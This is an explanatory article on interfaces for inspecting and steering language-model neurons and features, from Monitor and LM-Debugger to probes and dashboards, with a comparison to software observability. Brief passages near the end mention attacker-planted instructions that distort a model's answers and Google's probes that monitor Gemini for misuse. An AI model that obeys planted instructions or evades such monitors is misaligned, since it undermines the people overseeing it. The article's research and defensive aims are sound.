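# Interactive observability interfaces for inspecting and steering language model internals

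## What a language model's internals are and what these interfaces show

An observability interface is a display that lets a person inspect, and usually change, the internal state of a running language model. A language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Their users see the text that goes in and the text that comes out, but not the millions of numbers the program computes in between. An observability interface labels some of these numbers with words. A user can then see, for example, that units associated with currency were active while the model answered a question about spelling, switch those units off, and ask again.

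Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, built most of these tools for their own use. In autumn 2024, the company Goodfire and the non-profit lab Transluce each released a tool with an ordinary chat window.

### From a prompt to the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017, and they process a prompt in much the same way. A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The prompt "The train was late once" becomes five tokens. The model then looks up a vector, a fixed list of numbers, for each token. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that Meta released in July 2024 with downloadable weights, each vector has 4,096 numbers.

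These vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 in this model. Each layer adds to a token's vector twice rather than replacing it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. The layer's attention part first adds information from earlier tokens, so the vector at "once" carries some information about a train and lateness. Its MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward block) then works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final token with a stored vector for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Here, "again" might get 40 per cent and a full stop 20 per cent. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next.

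A neuron, in this field, is one unit in the hidden layer of an MLP. Each MLP in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 14,336 of them. A neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream at the current token, *g* and *u*, and combines them into a single number, its activation:

activation = Swish(*g*) × *u*, where Swish(*g*) = *g* / (1 + e^(−*g*))

The neuron then multiplies its fixed output vector by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps negative ones to values between −0.28 and zero, so *g* works as a gate on *u*. If *g* = 2 and *u* = 3, the activation is 1.76 × 3, or about 5.3. If *u* is −3 instead, the activation is about −5.3, and the neuron adds the same vector pointing the opposite way. A negative *g* doesn't fully close the gate. For example, *g* = −1 and *u* = −3 give an activation of −0.27 × −3, or about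 0.8.

In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) describe a neuron for which that last case matters. The neuron is in the final layer of OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and its output vector lies close to the vector for the token "again". They recorded its behaviour over some 20 million tokens of text. In 67.7 per cent of cases *g* was positive and *u* negative, so the neuron pushed the prediction away from "again"; the next word in the strongest of these cases was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". When both sums were positive, they found no pattern, and the top activations fell on "door" and on the end of "volcanoes". The activations clearly related to "again" only when both sums were negative, which happened 17.34 per cent of the time. In these cases "again" was often the correct next word, as after "once". A tool that listed only the neuron's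 largest positive activations would have missed this pattern, the clearest of the three.

### Why raw activations are unreadable

The model has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 neurons in total, and each has a new activation at every token. The five tokens about the train produce 2.3 million numbers, and the thirty tokens of standard preamble in Llama's chat format bring the total to sixteen million. In the letter announcing their lab, Transluce's founders described neuron activations as "megabytes of arbitrary floating-point numbers". Interpreting these numbers is harder than handling their volume. A computer can sort them in an instant, but the top entry would be something like "layer 31, neuron 9634, 0.8", and the model comes with no description of what its neurons respond to.

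A description is a short natural-language label meant to explain what a unit represents. A language model usually writes it from exemplars, the text passages that activate the unit most strongly. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) published descriptions of every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One of them begins "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning".

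Because an activation can be positive or negative, a neuron has two polarities. Choi and colleagues labelled each separately, producing more than 900,000 labels. Sometimes a neuron's two polarities are related. The most negative exemplars of one neuron mention Portland, Puget Sound and new homes in Kent, Washington. Its most positive exemplars include mentions of the eastern Sierra and East Coast beers, and a time stamp in US Eastern time. An interface that showed the strength of this neuron's activation without its sign would not distinguish the western references from the eastern ones.

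A description can also be accurate for its exemplars but wrong for the conversation being inspected. The exemplars come from the top of a neuron's activation range, but Choi and colleagues observed that neurons with a large influence on an answer may be only moderately active, in a range the label might not cover. Many neurons are also polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated concepts, so one short label can fit only part of what they do. In their own interface, the researchers found "bible" neurons that were active on text with no biblical content. Even a perfect description of this kind covers only when a neuron is active, not how later layers use the activation.

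Polysemantic neurons are the main reason why many researchers have turned to features instead. In the broad sense that Choi and colleagues use, a feature is any function from a model's internal state to a number, which makes a neuron's activation one example. Most builders of interfaces mean something narrower: a direction in activation space that a separate model has learned. That separate model is usually a sparse autoencoder. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* explains one that takes the residual stream at layer 19 of Llama-3-8B, expands it into a much longer list of numbers *h*, and reconstructs the original from that list. Training minimises

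(squared reconstruction error) + β × (sum of the entries of *h*)

where no entry of *h* can fall below zero and β sets the weight of the second term. That term makes active entries costly, so only a few are above zero on any token. Each entry is the activation of one feature, and the hope is that each feature stands for one concept.

Features also come without labels, and the wording of a label affects what a reader expects the feature to respond to. On Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, one feature of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has two descriptions written by different language models. One is the single word "lens", and the other is a sentence about camera-equipment terms that lists "lens" as the strongest. Only the first might lead a reader to expect the feature to respond to contact lenses.

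Researchers have not settled whether neurons or sparse autoencoder features are the better unit to use. Choi and colleagues found that neurons work well enough in practice and require much less compute, because there is no autoencoder to train. Gerstner and Schütze cite recent studies in which sparse autoencoders did not always beat simpler baselines. Goodfire reported that some features were easy to steer with, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. The company conjectured that a concept may be spread over several layers, while the autoencoder covers only one.

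### Monitor

Transluce, founded by Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, released its observability interface, Monitor, in October 2024. Monitor works only on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and depends on the neuron descriptions by Choi and colleagues. After the user chats with the model, Monitor shows which described concepts were active. Its AI linter automatically groups active neurons with related descriptions, so the user can read a few clusters instead of a long list. The user can also search the descriptions for a concept, or steer the model by strengthening or suppressing a set of neurons and having it answer again.

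A comment beneath Transluce's founding letter describes one such session. The commenter asked Llama how many rs are in "berry", and it answered zero. Monitor showed clusters of active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is the abbreviation for rupees. When the commenter suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly answered two. This is a single anecdote, and the commenter doesn't report testing whether suppressing unrelated neurons would also have changed the answer.

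### Ways of interacting with a model's internals

Monitor is one of many possible designs. In *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) sort such tools along four dimensions. The right-hand column below shows how Monitor, which they did not classify, fits their definitions.

| Dimension | Options | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction: what the user does | inspect, steer, edit | inspect, steer |
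| Target: which internals | activations, components, circuits, parameters | activations |
| Referent: what the internals are taken to represent | concepts, computations, information about the user, behaviour | concepts |
| Purpose | mechanistic understanding, sensemaking, decision support, auditing, control | auditing, control |

In this scheme, steering generally means turning something up or down by degrees, while editing means making a targeted change or removal, so setting a neuron to zero could count as either. Components are parts such as attention heads and MLPs, circuits are small subnetworks that carry out a particular behaviour, and parameters are the model's weights. "Sensemaking" means using the model to study something else. For example, a student might study Shakespeare's style through the concepts active in the model when it processes a passage of *Macbeth*. Decision support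 helps users judge how far to rely on an answer.

A display can most easily be wrong about its referent, or what the internals are taken to represent, because that is an interpretation and not a fact about the software. Monitor and TalkTuner, a dashboard from 2024, both work with activations. Monitor presents them as concepts, while TalkTuner presents them as the model's representation of the user's demographic attributes and lets the user change that representation.

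Huang and colleagues place eleven interfaces in this space. Eight work on activations and none on parameters. Only three are for lay users: TalkTuner, Neural Transparency (which charts the traits that a custom chatbot is likely to express), and a follow-up that updates the chart during a conversation. Huang and colleagues conclude that the rest mainly benefit auditors and safety researchers. Their table only lists examples, so it doesn't show how common lay tools are. All three lay tools also share at least one author with the paper, perhaps because the group knows its own work best or because few others have worked on such tools.

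They also note that lay users care more about knowing how confident a model is and what its answer draws on than about understanding its internals. If so, the scarcity may partly reflect low demand for Monitor-type displays.

### What a reader can use in late 2026

These interfaces need direct access to a model's activations, so the public ones cover models with downloadable weights, not the models behind ChatGPT or Claude.

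Neuronpedia offers the widest choice. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created it, and it has been open source since March 2025. Users can search more than 50 million features and other vectors, either by the meaning of their descriptions or by running a text through a model to see which ones respond. The site also has a steering page with a chat mode, and it hosts models from GPT-2 Small, released in 2019, to DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Its Circuit Tracer draws a graph of the features that led to an output. Anthropic, which helped release the tool, says users can also modify feature values there and watch the output change.

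The newest tools present a model's internals in forms other than lists of labelled units. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and Ong, 2026) provides a chat page where a second model describes the activations of a 70-billion-parameter Llama in words, with ready-made scenarios on deception and planning. Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced that tool in May 2026 and the Jacobian Lens in July. The lens is meant to expose intermediate steps that a model never writes down. In Neuronpedia's example, a Qwen model correctly answers how many legs the web-spinning animal has without writing "spider". Speed used to limit what such a site could host, but Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, reports more than 40 times the throughput of a standard software library on large models.

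Monitor's code is available in Transluce's *observatory* (2024) under the permissive MIT licence, so the tool can outlive any website that Transluce runs for it. The lab's GitHub page, *Open & Scalable Technology for Understanding AI Systems*, lists the last update as March 2026. Setting up a private copy requires access keys from OpenAI, Anthropic and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, as well as some comfort with the command line, which will put off most non-specialists. Transluce has also built a different sort of tool, an assistant that answers questions about another model's internal states. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) invite readers of *Predictive Concept Decoders* to chat with it.

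GLUScope, the tool used to find the "again" neuron, is a website for researchers. It has no chat window and doesn't support steering. It has pages for a handful of OLMo-7B neurons, with sixteen text examples for each kind of activation under each combination of signs. A downloadable dataset covers all the other neurons. Goodfire's Llama 3 demo is no longer an option. A February 2026 notice marks both the demo and its programming interface as deprecated.

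Within minutes of opening one of the working tools, a user will probably have an explanation for something a model did. The commenter with the "berry" question got an explanation about rupees, along with a corrected answer. That explanation may be right, but another language model wrote the labels, and suppressing the neurons may have changed more than the one thing the labels named. When can a user learn something true about the model from such a display?

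## Interactive tools for looking inside neural networks before automatic descriptions

Researchers first tested that question on image classifiers, which had live displays nine years before Monitor. The early tools differed mainly in whether they let a person watch units respond, browse pictures of what activates them, or switch them off. Users of nearly all these tools still had to work out for themselves what each unit represented.

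### Watching and switching units in vision models

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues released the Deep Visualization Toolbox with their 2015 paper, *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*. The program plotted a classifier's activations live while the user moved objects in front of a webcam. The classifier was a near copy of AlexNet, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Each layer of such a network has multiple channels, and each channel applies one learned filter at every position in the image, so its activations form a small map. Researchers usually treat the whole channel as one unit. For the fifth layer, the program tiled 256 of these maps, each 13 by 13, on a single screen.

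Channel 151 on that layer responded to faces, although none of the 1,000 categories is a face. The nine training images that activated it most all showed people, which would have suggested the label "human face". In the live display, the channel also responded to a cat and a photograph of lions. Another channel had dog faces and no flowers among its top nine images, yet it responded to flowers on a blanket. A user can correct such a label with live input, but only if they happen to try the right object.

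The toolbox also showed synthetic images, which an algorithm had optimised to activate a unit strongly. The algorithm starts from some image *x*, typically random noise, and repeats the step

*x* ← *r*(*x* + *η* × ∂*a*/∂*x*)

Here *a* is the unit's activation, the gradient ∂*a*/∂*x* shows how a small change in each pixel affects *a*, *η* sets the step size, and *r* is a clean-up operation such as a slight blur. Without *r*, the result tends to be a fine-grained pattern that activates the unit but doesn't look like anything recognisable. Applying *r* makes the images look more natural, partly because researchers chose an *r* that has this effect.

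This technique, known as feature visualization, became a way to browse whole networks. In 2019, researchers at Google and OpenAI published activation atlases. They averaged the activations from many image patches in groups, drew a synthetic image for each group and placed similar groups near each other, like a map. OpenAI's *Microscope*, a website launched in 2020, showed pictures of every significant layer and neuron of eight vision models, so that researchers could look up a unit and share what they found.

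A picture of what activates a unit doesn't show what the network uses that unit for. In *GAN Dissection* (2018), Bau, Zhu and colleagues investigated this by switching units off and on in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce images instead of classifying them. Their networks generated scenes such as churches, kitchens and conference rooms.

They first matched units to objects. A separate model marked the pixels in each generated image that showed a given object, such as a table, and they compared this region with the region where a unit was highly active. Their score was the area the two regions share divided by the area that at least one covers. If each region covers 100 pixels and 50 of those pixels are in both, the score is 50/150, or 0.33. One unit of the dining-room GAN scored 0.34 for tables, which they considered high.

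They then chose 20 of a layer's 512 units for each type of object, this time by their effect on the output, and set those units to zero. In conference rooms, most of the people, curtains and windows disappeared. Tables and chairs shrank but rarely disappeared, perhaps because the GAN had learned that a conference room always has them. Setting 20 "door" units to a high value added a door to a building, in a size and style that suited the building, but never added one to the sky or a tree. A correctly labeled unit can still have no visible effect, because later layers may cancel its contribution.

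The project page for *GAN Dissection* gives examples of single units in a GAN that generates images of churches, such as unit 365, which draws trees, and unit 43, which draws domes. Anyone could experiment with such units in GANPaint, a demo that *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Network* calls a "semantic paintbrush". The user brushed over part of a picture, and the program activated or deactivated units there to add or remove objects.

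Bau and colleagues also used the method to repair images. In about ten minutes, they looked at the ten images that most activated each of 512 units and picked out 20 units that seemed to cause visible flaws. Setting those units to zero improved a standard measure of realism, on which lower is better, from 43.16 to 27.14. Setting 20 random units to zero gave 43.17. Human raters preferred the repaired image to the original 72.4 per cent of the time, compared with 49.9 per cent for the random units.

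### Do the pictures help people predict a unit?

Someone who understands what a unit responds to should be able to predict its response to a new image. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) built an experiment on this idea in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine reference images that activated a unit of the classifier InceptionV1 very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. The reference images were synthetic in some trials and ordinary photographs in others, which the researchers had intended only as a baseline.

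Photographs, the baseline, helped participants more than synthetic images did. Ten participants were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 92 per cent with photographs, and they gave correct answers 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without any reference images, they did little better than guessing. In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy was 72 per cent with synthetic images and 91 per cent with photographs. Those who knew convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't. Showing fewer reference images lowered accuracy, to 73 per cent with a single strongly activating photograph.

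Synthetic images might still isolate what a unit responds to better than photographs, in which a dog's eyes nearly always come with a dog's face. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this by covering a different patch in each of two copies of a photograph and asking crowd workers which copy activated the unit more. They were right 60 per cent of the time without reference images, about 67 per cent with synthetic ones, and about as often with photographs. Always choosing the copy that left the main object more visible would have scored 63 per cent, so people could do nearly as well without knowing anything about the unit. Even the two researchers who had designed the task beat the crowd workers by only one to six percentage points.

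Both experiments used photographs that activate a unit unusually strongly. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, also tried less extreme ones. They first ran the easy version of the task on nine vision models and collected 76,000 valid responses. Accuracy with natural photographs as references was about 80 per cent, and newer and larger models were no easier to interpret than InceptionV1, from 2014. For two models, they then replaced the top photographs in the question with ones from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations and kept the same references. Accuracy fell sharply with natural references and almost to chance with synthetic ones.

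A photograph at the 99th percentile activates a unit more than 99% of other photographs do. If people can't generalise even that far from the top exemplars, a label based on the same exemplars may not generalise much further. Monitor's descriptions also come from top exemplars, so they share this weakness. The percentages for images may not hold for text.

### From attention patterns to vocabulary tokens

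Exemplars for a text unit take longer to read than a grid of photographs, and the first tools for language models mostly left users to find the patterns themselves. LSTMVis (2018) was made for LSTMs, the recurrent networks common before transformers. A user selected a phrase, and the tool found the hidden units that stayed active throughout it and other passages where the same units were active. BertViz (2019) drew lines between tokens to show how strongly each attention head connected them. exBERT (2020) added a search for words that the model represents similarly. Google's Language Interpretability Tool (2020) highlighted the input words that mattered most to a prediction and let users edit the text to see whether the prediction changed. These tools let users change the input but not the activations.

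*LM-Debugger* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022), the nearest forerunner of Monitor, lets users inspect and steer a language model's internals. It runs GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It labels the model's MLP neurons with tokens from the vocabulary, and users can search those tokens by keyword and turn neurons on or off.

The method starts from the fact that an MLP's output is a sum with one term per neuron:

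MLP output = *m*₁**v**₁ + *m*₂**v**₂ + … + *m*ₙ**v**ₙ

Here *mᵢ* is the activation of neuron *i*, and **v***ᵢ* is its fixed output vector, which Geva and colleagues call a value vector. Each GPT-2 neuron computes one weighted sum, without a separate gate, and applies a function that maps negative numbers to values close to zero, so the problem of two polarities hardly arises.

LM-Debugger compares each value vector with the token vectors that GPT-2 uses to choose its next token, and lists the tokens that score highest. For one value vector, the list includes "successful", "optimal" and "perfect". If a value vector scores 3 for "teacher" and 0.1 for "again", and its neuron has an activation of 2, the neuron adds 6 to the score of "teacher" and 0.2 to that of "again", ignoring normalisation and the effects of later layers.

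The tool also applies this comparison to the running total before and after each MLP, which shows roughly what GPT-2 would predict if it stopped there. Geva and colleagues tried it on "This book is for", which could continue with a purpose or a reader. At layer 4 of 24, the leading tokens included "example" and "instance". At layer 15 they were "sale", "anyone", "the" and "ages", and by layer 20 they were "anyone", "beginners", "adults" and "readers". To see what produced the change, the user can click on the ten strongest value vectors in each layer, which gives 240 token lists for one predicted word.

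Searching by keyword is quicker when the user already has a concept in mind. For the input "My wife is working as a", GPT-2's top predictions were "nurse", "teacher" and "waitress". Geva and colleagues searched for "software", "developer" and "engineer", found two value vectors with fitting tokens, and turned both on. Changing these two neurons, out of about 98,000, made the top predictions "software", "programmer", "consultant" and "developer". LM-Debugger turns a neuron on by raising its activation to that of the strongest neuron in the same layer, and turns it off by setting its activation to zero.

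Geva and colleagues present this as a way to fix undesirable predictions, but the experiment doesn't remove GPT-2's association between wives and nursing or show where it comes from. Turning on neurons that promote software words might well have the same effect on a sentence about a husband, but they don't report that comparison.

Geva and colleagues also steered the tone of restaurant reviews. They found value vectors by searching for words such as "superb" and "boring", then used the tool's clusters of similar vectors to find more, ending up with five positive and six negative ones. Without intervention, GPT-2 continued "Service in this place is" with "a bit of a mess". With the positive vectors it wrote "a good place to make the right efforts to make", and with the negative ones "a waste of a bunch of crap that is too". They count all their examples as successes, but they show only four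 prompts, with continuations of ten tokens, and one of the negative continuations, "too far for us to get lost", is not clearly negative. They also report no comparison with randomly chosen neurons, the kind of control that Bau and colleagues had used when switching off units in their GAN.

A token list shows what a neuron pushes the output towards, but not what kind of text activates it. The keyword search matches words, not meanings, so a search for "programmer" would miss a value vector whose list contains only "compiler" and "debugging". Monitor's semantic search is meant to solve this problem.

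### Who names the units?

LM-Debugger produces its token lists automatically, but users have to decide what concept each list represents, and they can name the value vectors themselves. The concept isn't always obvious, as with one of the six "negative" vectors, whose list begins "trivial, dismiss, rigid, unsupported, only" and could equally suggest the language of argument. GAN Dissection had automated this step for images, but its labels came from a fixed set of 336 object classes, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials, plus the halves of objects. A unit that responded to anything else could at best get the closest available label.

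People are too slow to name every neuron in a whole language model. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that using people to test the roughly 7,000 units of InceptionV1 would cost about $25,000. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 307,200 neurons. At one minute per neuron, naming them all would take 5,120 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, May 2023) used GPT-4 to describe what activated individual neurons. GPT-4 received passages of text with a neuron's activation at each token and wrote a short description of what activated it (Atkinson and Feucht, *Automated Interpretability*, 2024). Bills and colleagues then had GPT-4 predict the activations from the description alone, and scored the description by how well the predictions matched the real activations. A public viewer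 showed the descriptions and activations for all 307,200 neurons.

They also grouped the descriptions by turning each one into an embedding (a vector that represents its meaning), clustering the embeddings and asking GPT-4 to label each cluster. The software developer Simon Willison quotes this method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a blog post named after the paper. Monitor later grouped descriptions in a similar way, but only for the neurons active in a conversation.

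Most of the descriptions were poor. In its announcement, OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3 per cent, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons were not very interesting. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4. A description such as "active on full stops" also could not show whether the neuron was making a capital letter more likely or helping to count sentences. LM-Debugger's token lists might reveal the effect on capital letters, but GPT-4 did not have this information.

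*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether the neurons behind the same descriptions were active on all text about the described concept and no other text, and whether they had a causal role in how GPT-2 XL processed that concept. Even the highest-scoring descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect. These error rates don't apply directly to Monitor, whose descriptions come from a later version of the GPT-4 method that uses models trained specifically to write and score them.

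## What the comparison with software observability offers and where it fails

Even when a language model can label every neuron, a screen has room for only a few of the labels. Which ones to show depends on the questions the interface should answer. LM-Debugger shows which tokens a neuron promotes, which helps a researcher more than someone who wants to know why a chatbot miscounted the rs in "berry". Transluce followed the example of software engineering, where observability is an established practice. Software engineers had borrowed the word from control theory, the mathematics of regulating machines and processes.

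### Two older meanings of observability

The engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced the concept of observability around 1960. By his definition, a system is observable if a record of its inputs and outputs over some period is enough to work out its initial internal state.

MIT's *State-Space Systems* (2010), a set of lecture notes, has an example with two variables. They could stand for how far two cups of tea are above room temperature. With no outside heating, the cups cool at different rates:

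*x*₁′ = −2*x*₁ and *x*₂′ = −*x*₂

The prime marks a rate of change. If the only sensor reads *y* = 3*x*₁, the second cup could be at any temperature without affecting the reading, so *x*₂ is unobservable. A sensor that reads *y* = 3*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ combines the two temperatures, but both can be calculated from the reading and how fast it falls. Suppose *y* is 7 and falling at a rate of 10. Then 3*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ = 7 and 6*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ = 10, which gives *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 2.

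Kálmán's rank condition extends this to any number of variables, *n*. Write the cooling rates as a matrix *A* and the sensor's weights as a row *C*. The system is observable exactly when the matrix with rows

*C*, *CA*, *CA*², …, *CA*ⁿ⁻¹

has rank *n*, which for a single sensor means that no row is a weighted sum of the others. The first sensor gives the rows (3, 0) and (−6, 0). The second row is just −2 times the first, so the rank is 1 and the test fails. The mixed sensor gives (3, 2) and (−6, −2), which have rank 2.

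A language model with public weights easily passes this kind of test, because anyone with the weights and the full text of a conversation can rerun the model and compute every activation. But Kálmán's theory starts from variables that already have a meaning, such as temperature, and a neuron's activation does not come with one.

Observability has a looser meaning in software. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source toolkit, defines it as being able to ask questions about a system from the outside, including questions about problems nobody foresaw. To make that possible, a program sends out telemetry: logs (timestamped messages), metrics (numbers aggregated over time, such as an error rate) and traces (records that follow one request through all the services that handle it).

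In the primer's example of an unreliable shop, the site stays up, but customers who add black shoes to their cart don't always get black shoes. With rich enough telemetry, an engineer could compare fields such as the browser and the product page across the traces of the affected orders, even though nobody had planned for this bug. OpenTelemetry calls a program properly instrumented when developers can troubleshoot it without adding more instrumentation.

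Engineers often contrast observability with monitoring, which compares a fixed set of measurements with thresholds chosen in advance. Despite its name, Transluce's Monitor is meant for unplanned questions.

### Monitor as a debugging tool

In the "berry" session, the activations served as telemetry. The AI linter is named after code linters, which scan source code for suspicious patterns such as an unused variable. The AI linter grouped the currency neurons and flagged them as a possible spurious cue. From such a cluster, a user can go back to the individual neurons and the exemplars behind their descriptions, much as an engineer traces an error message to its source.

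Transluce's design rests on three principles. AI should surface the findings, because no one can read hundreds of thousands of activations. Users should be able to trace a finding to its evidence, because the AI may be wrong. And users should base a fix on their understanding of the failure, so a user who finds currency neurons suppresses them instead of rewording the question until the answer is right. Rewording might well be quicker, but it wouldn't explain the original failure.

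### Where the comparison breaks down

Engineers choose what each log field means. One of OpenTelemetry's sample fields is `http.response.status_code`, with the value 200, and its meaning is clear even if a bug puts the wrong number there. Nobody assigned meanings to neurons, so both human experts and automated systems have to guess them from exemplars. Choi and colleagues report that their automated descriptions are similar in quality to a human expert's on automated metrics, and that an 8-billion-parameter model can write them cheaply. This suggests that automation loses little quality compared with the expert's guesses, but not that either set of descriptions is correct.

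Software engineers also have to decide in advance what to record. If they didn't log which browser a customer used, they may have to ship new code and wait for the bug to happen again. A model's user can read any activation, and can rerun the same text to get one that the interface didn't save. By OpenTelemetry's standard, the model is fully instrumented from the start. Its user may still not know why it gave an answer, because the activations are hard to interpret, and recording more of them won't solve that.

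Exemplars are less like traces than they seem. A software trace covers one request and might show that the payment service was waiting for a database. Exemplars come from other texts, so they can show why a neuron has the label "currency" but not why the model answered zero. An attribution is closer to a trace because it concerns the current conversation, although it is only an estimate.

Finally, a software team can set an alert for when pages take longer than two seconds to load, but nobody has specified which neurons should be active while a model counts letters. A designer could record typical activity and flag departures from it, but a question about an obscure subject would also cause departures, and a mistake the model makes habitually might not. The user therefore has to judge whether a concept belongs, which is easy when the concept of rupees is active while the model answers a spelling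 question, but much harder when the user asks about a contract and doesn't know which legal concepts are relevant.

### A few dials instead of half a million numbers

Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) start instead from what users need to know. In *The System Model and the User Model*, they argue that chatbots should have instrument panels, as cars have fuel gauges and ovens have thermometers. They propose that the panel show the network's internal model of the person using it (the User Model) and its model of itself (the System Model).

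Viégas and Wattenberg's example of a User Model comes from Portuguese, where speakers usually have to choose a gender for the person they are addressing. ChatGPT used masculine forms with one user, even while helping her choose clothes for a formal event, and switched to feminine forms when she mentioned a dress. In English, she would have seen no sign of this. A System Model display might show whether the chatbot is producing fiction or fact. They expect simple gauges to be enough, with sudden changes highlighted, but they wouldn't display everything they could read. For example, a coding assistant may contain an accurate estimate of a developer's skill, which some developers would find insulting to see.

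The proposal assumes that networks contain interpretable models of this kind. Viégas and Wattenberg called their argument tentative, and they had not then run user studies or found specific evidence of a User Model or System Model in any large system. They also considered the objection that a readout could help a malicious user steer a chatbot towards harmful output. They thought the benefits would probably outweigh this risk, just as a speedometer is worth having even though it tempts some drivers to see how fast the car can go.

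A year later, they and their colleagues built the User Model half of the panel. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, describe TalkTuner, which displays LLaMa2Chat-13B's estimates of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. It gets them from linear probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a label from a model's activations. Each of these computes

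*p* = σ(*θ*₁*x*₁ + *θ*₂*x*₂ + … + *θ*₅₁₂₀*x*₅₁₂₀), where σ(*s*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

The *x* values are the 5,120 numbers in the residual stream at one layer and token, and the *θ* values are weights learned in training. A weighted sum of 2, for example, gives a probability of 88 per cent.

To train and test the probes, the researchers had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write 13,900 conversations with imaginary users with specified attributes. They kept a fifth for testing, on which the best probe for each attribute was right 94 to 98 per cent of the time.

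Probes partly solve the naming problem, because the designer chooses the label first and can then measure how often the probe predicts it correctly. But Chen and colleagues measured accuracy on generated conversations with invented users. When they used GPT-4 to check the conversations, it couldn't conclusively determine a user's education unless the text stated it, yet the education probe was 96 per cent accurate. The probe may have learned stereotypes that language models use when playing less educated people, and real users might not fit them. The researchers also dropped a non-binary gender category, partly because the generated data conflated it with sexual orientation.

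A probe detects only what someone trained it to detect. None of TalkTuner's four dials would have revealed the rupees, so in software terms TalkTuner is closer to monitoring than to observability. Monitor can show a concept nobody thought to look for, but its labels are less certain.

In *Dashboards for AI*, a later version of their argument, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) cite Transluce and Goodfire as builders of displays that give some information about the System Model. They also suggest that widely useful dials could lead to standards, as speedometers go with speed limits. Such standards would supply part of the missing specification, at least for a few quantities. They think people will struggle to agree on limits before seeing any readings.

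### How much of the machinery to show

Showing a probe's output as a percentage can make the probe look more reliable than it is. Viégas and Wattenberg propose letting users see when the output is unstable. When a Tesla waits at a traffic light, the cars on its screen sometimes jump between lanes, which reminds the driver that the system's picture of the road is imperfect. A chatbot display that switched back and forth between "adult" and "child" could likewise prompt the user to state their age.

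Designers call the perceivable boundaries between a system's parts its seams. The computer scientist Mark Weiser advocated "beautiful seams", and later researchers developed seamful design, which deliberately reveals some seams. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language models in *PatchLens*. Like earlier researchers, they hold that every system hides something, so designers must choose which boundaries to reveal. A chat window presents a reply as one block of text, while the model makes a prediction at every position in the prompt and runs again for each new token.

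PatchLens shows this process as a grid, with a row for each input token and a column for each layer. Each cell contains the vocabulary token closest to the model's internal state at that point, much like LM-Debugger's readout of the running total. Users can drag a cell from one prompt to another. In the main example, dragging a cell from "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" to the same layer of "The Colosseum is in the city of" changes the prediction from "Rome" to "Paris".

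These readouts apply the same operation that produces the model's output, and they don't depend on another model's descriptions. Lincroft and colleagues preferred this to more faithful methods partly because those add a step that the researchers would have to explain in the interface. The readouts can still mislead, since later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10. A successful drag shows only that one internal state affected the output for one prompt. The researchers put these caveats beside the results because they expect people not to read warnings placed elsewhere.

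In Monitor, the most important distinction is between a recorded activation and its description, which is a guess at what the activation means. If the interface hides this distinction, the description looks like recorded data, such as a field in a software log. The exemplars show the difference, but only to users who read them.

### What companies sell as AI observability

The phrase "AI observability" more often refers to commercial products that record what goes into and comes out of a model. Grafana's *AI observability* shows conversations, tool calls (requests a model makes to other software), response times, cost and quality. With Datadog, a developer can search for traces that contain "purchase" but not "discount" and use at least 20 tokens. For the "berry" question, such a product could store the prompt, the cost and the answer "zero", but its record would not include the rupees.

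*AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (Sisodia, 2026) divides monitoring into five layers: a model's internals, its stated confidence, its written reasoning and actions, operational data, and the hardware. The survey found no system that connected signals across these layers. Its example for the internals is probes that recover statements such as "Greg works as a nurse" from activations. When an attacker planted instructions in the text, the recovered statements reflected the text's content more faithfully than the model's own answers did. Sisodia classes this work as research.

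Google has deployed other probes to detect misuse in the public versions of Gemini, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026). They found that existing probe designs performed worse on inputs much longer than the training examples, and that pairing probes with a prompted language model gave good accuracy with little compute. Google chose in advance what these probes detect, and it uses them to catch misuse rather than to inform the person chatting.

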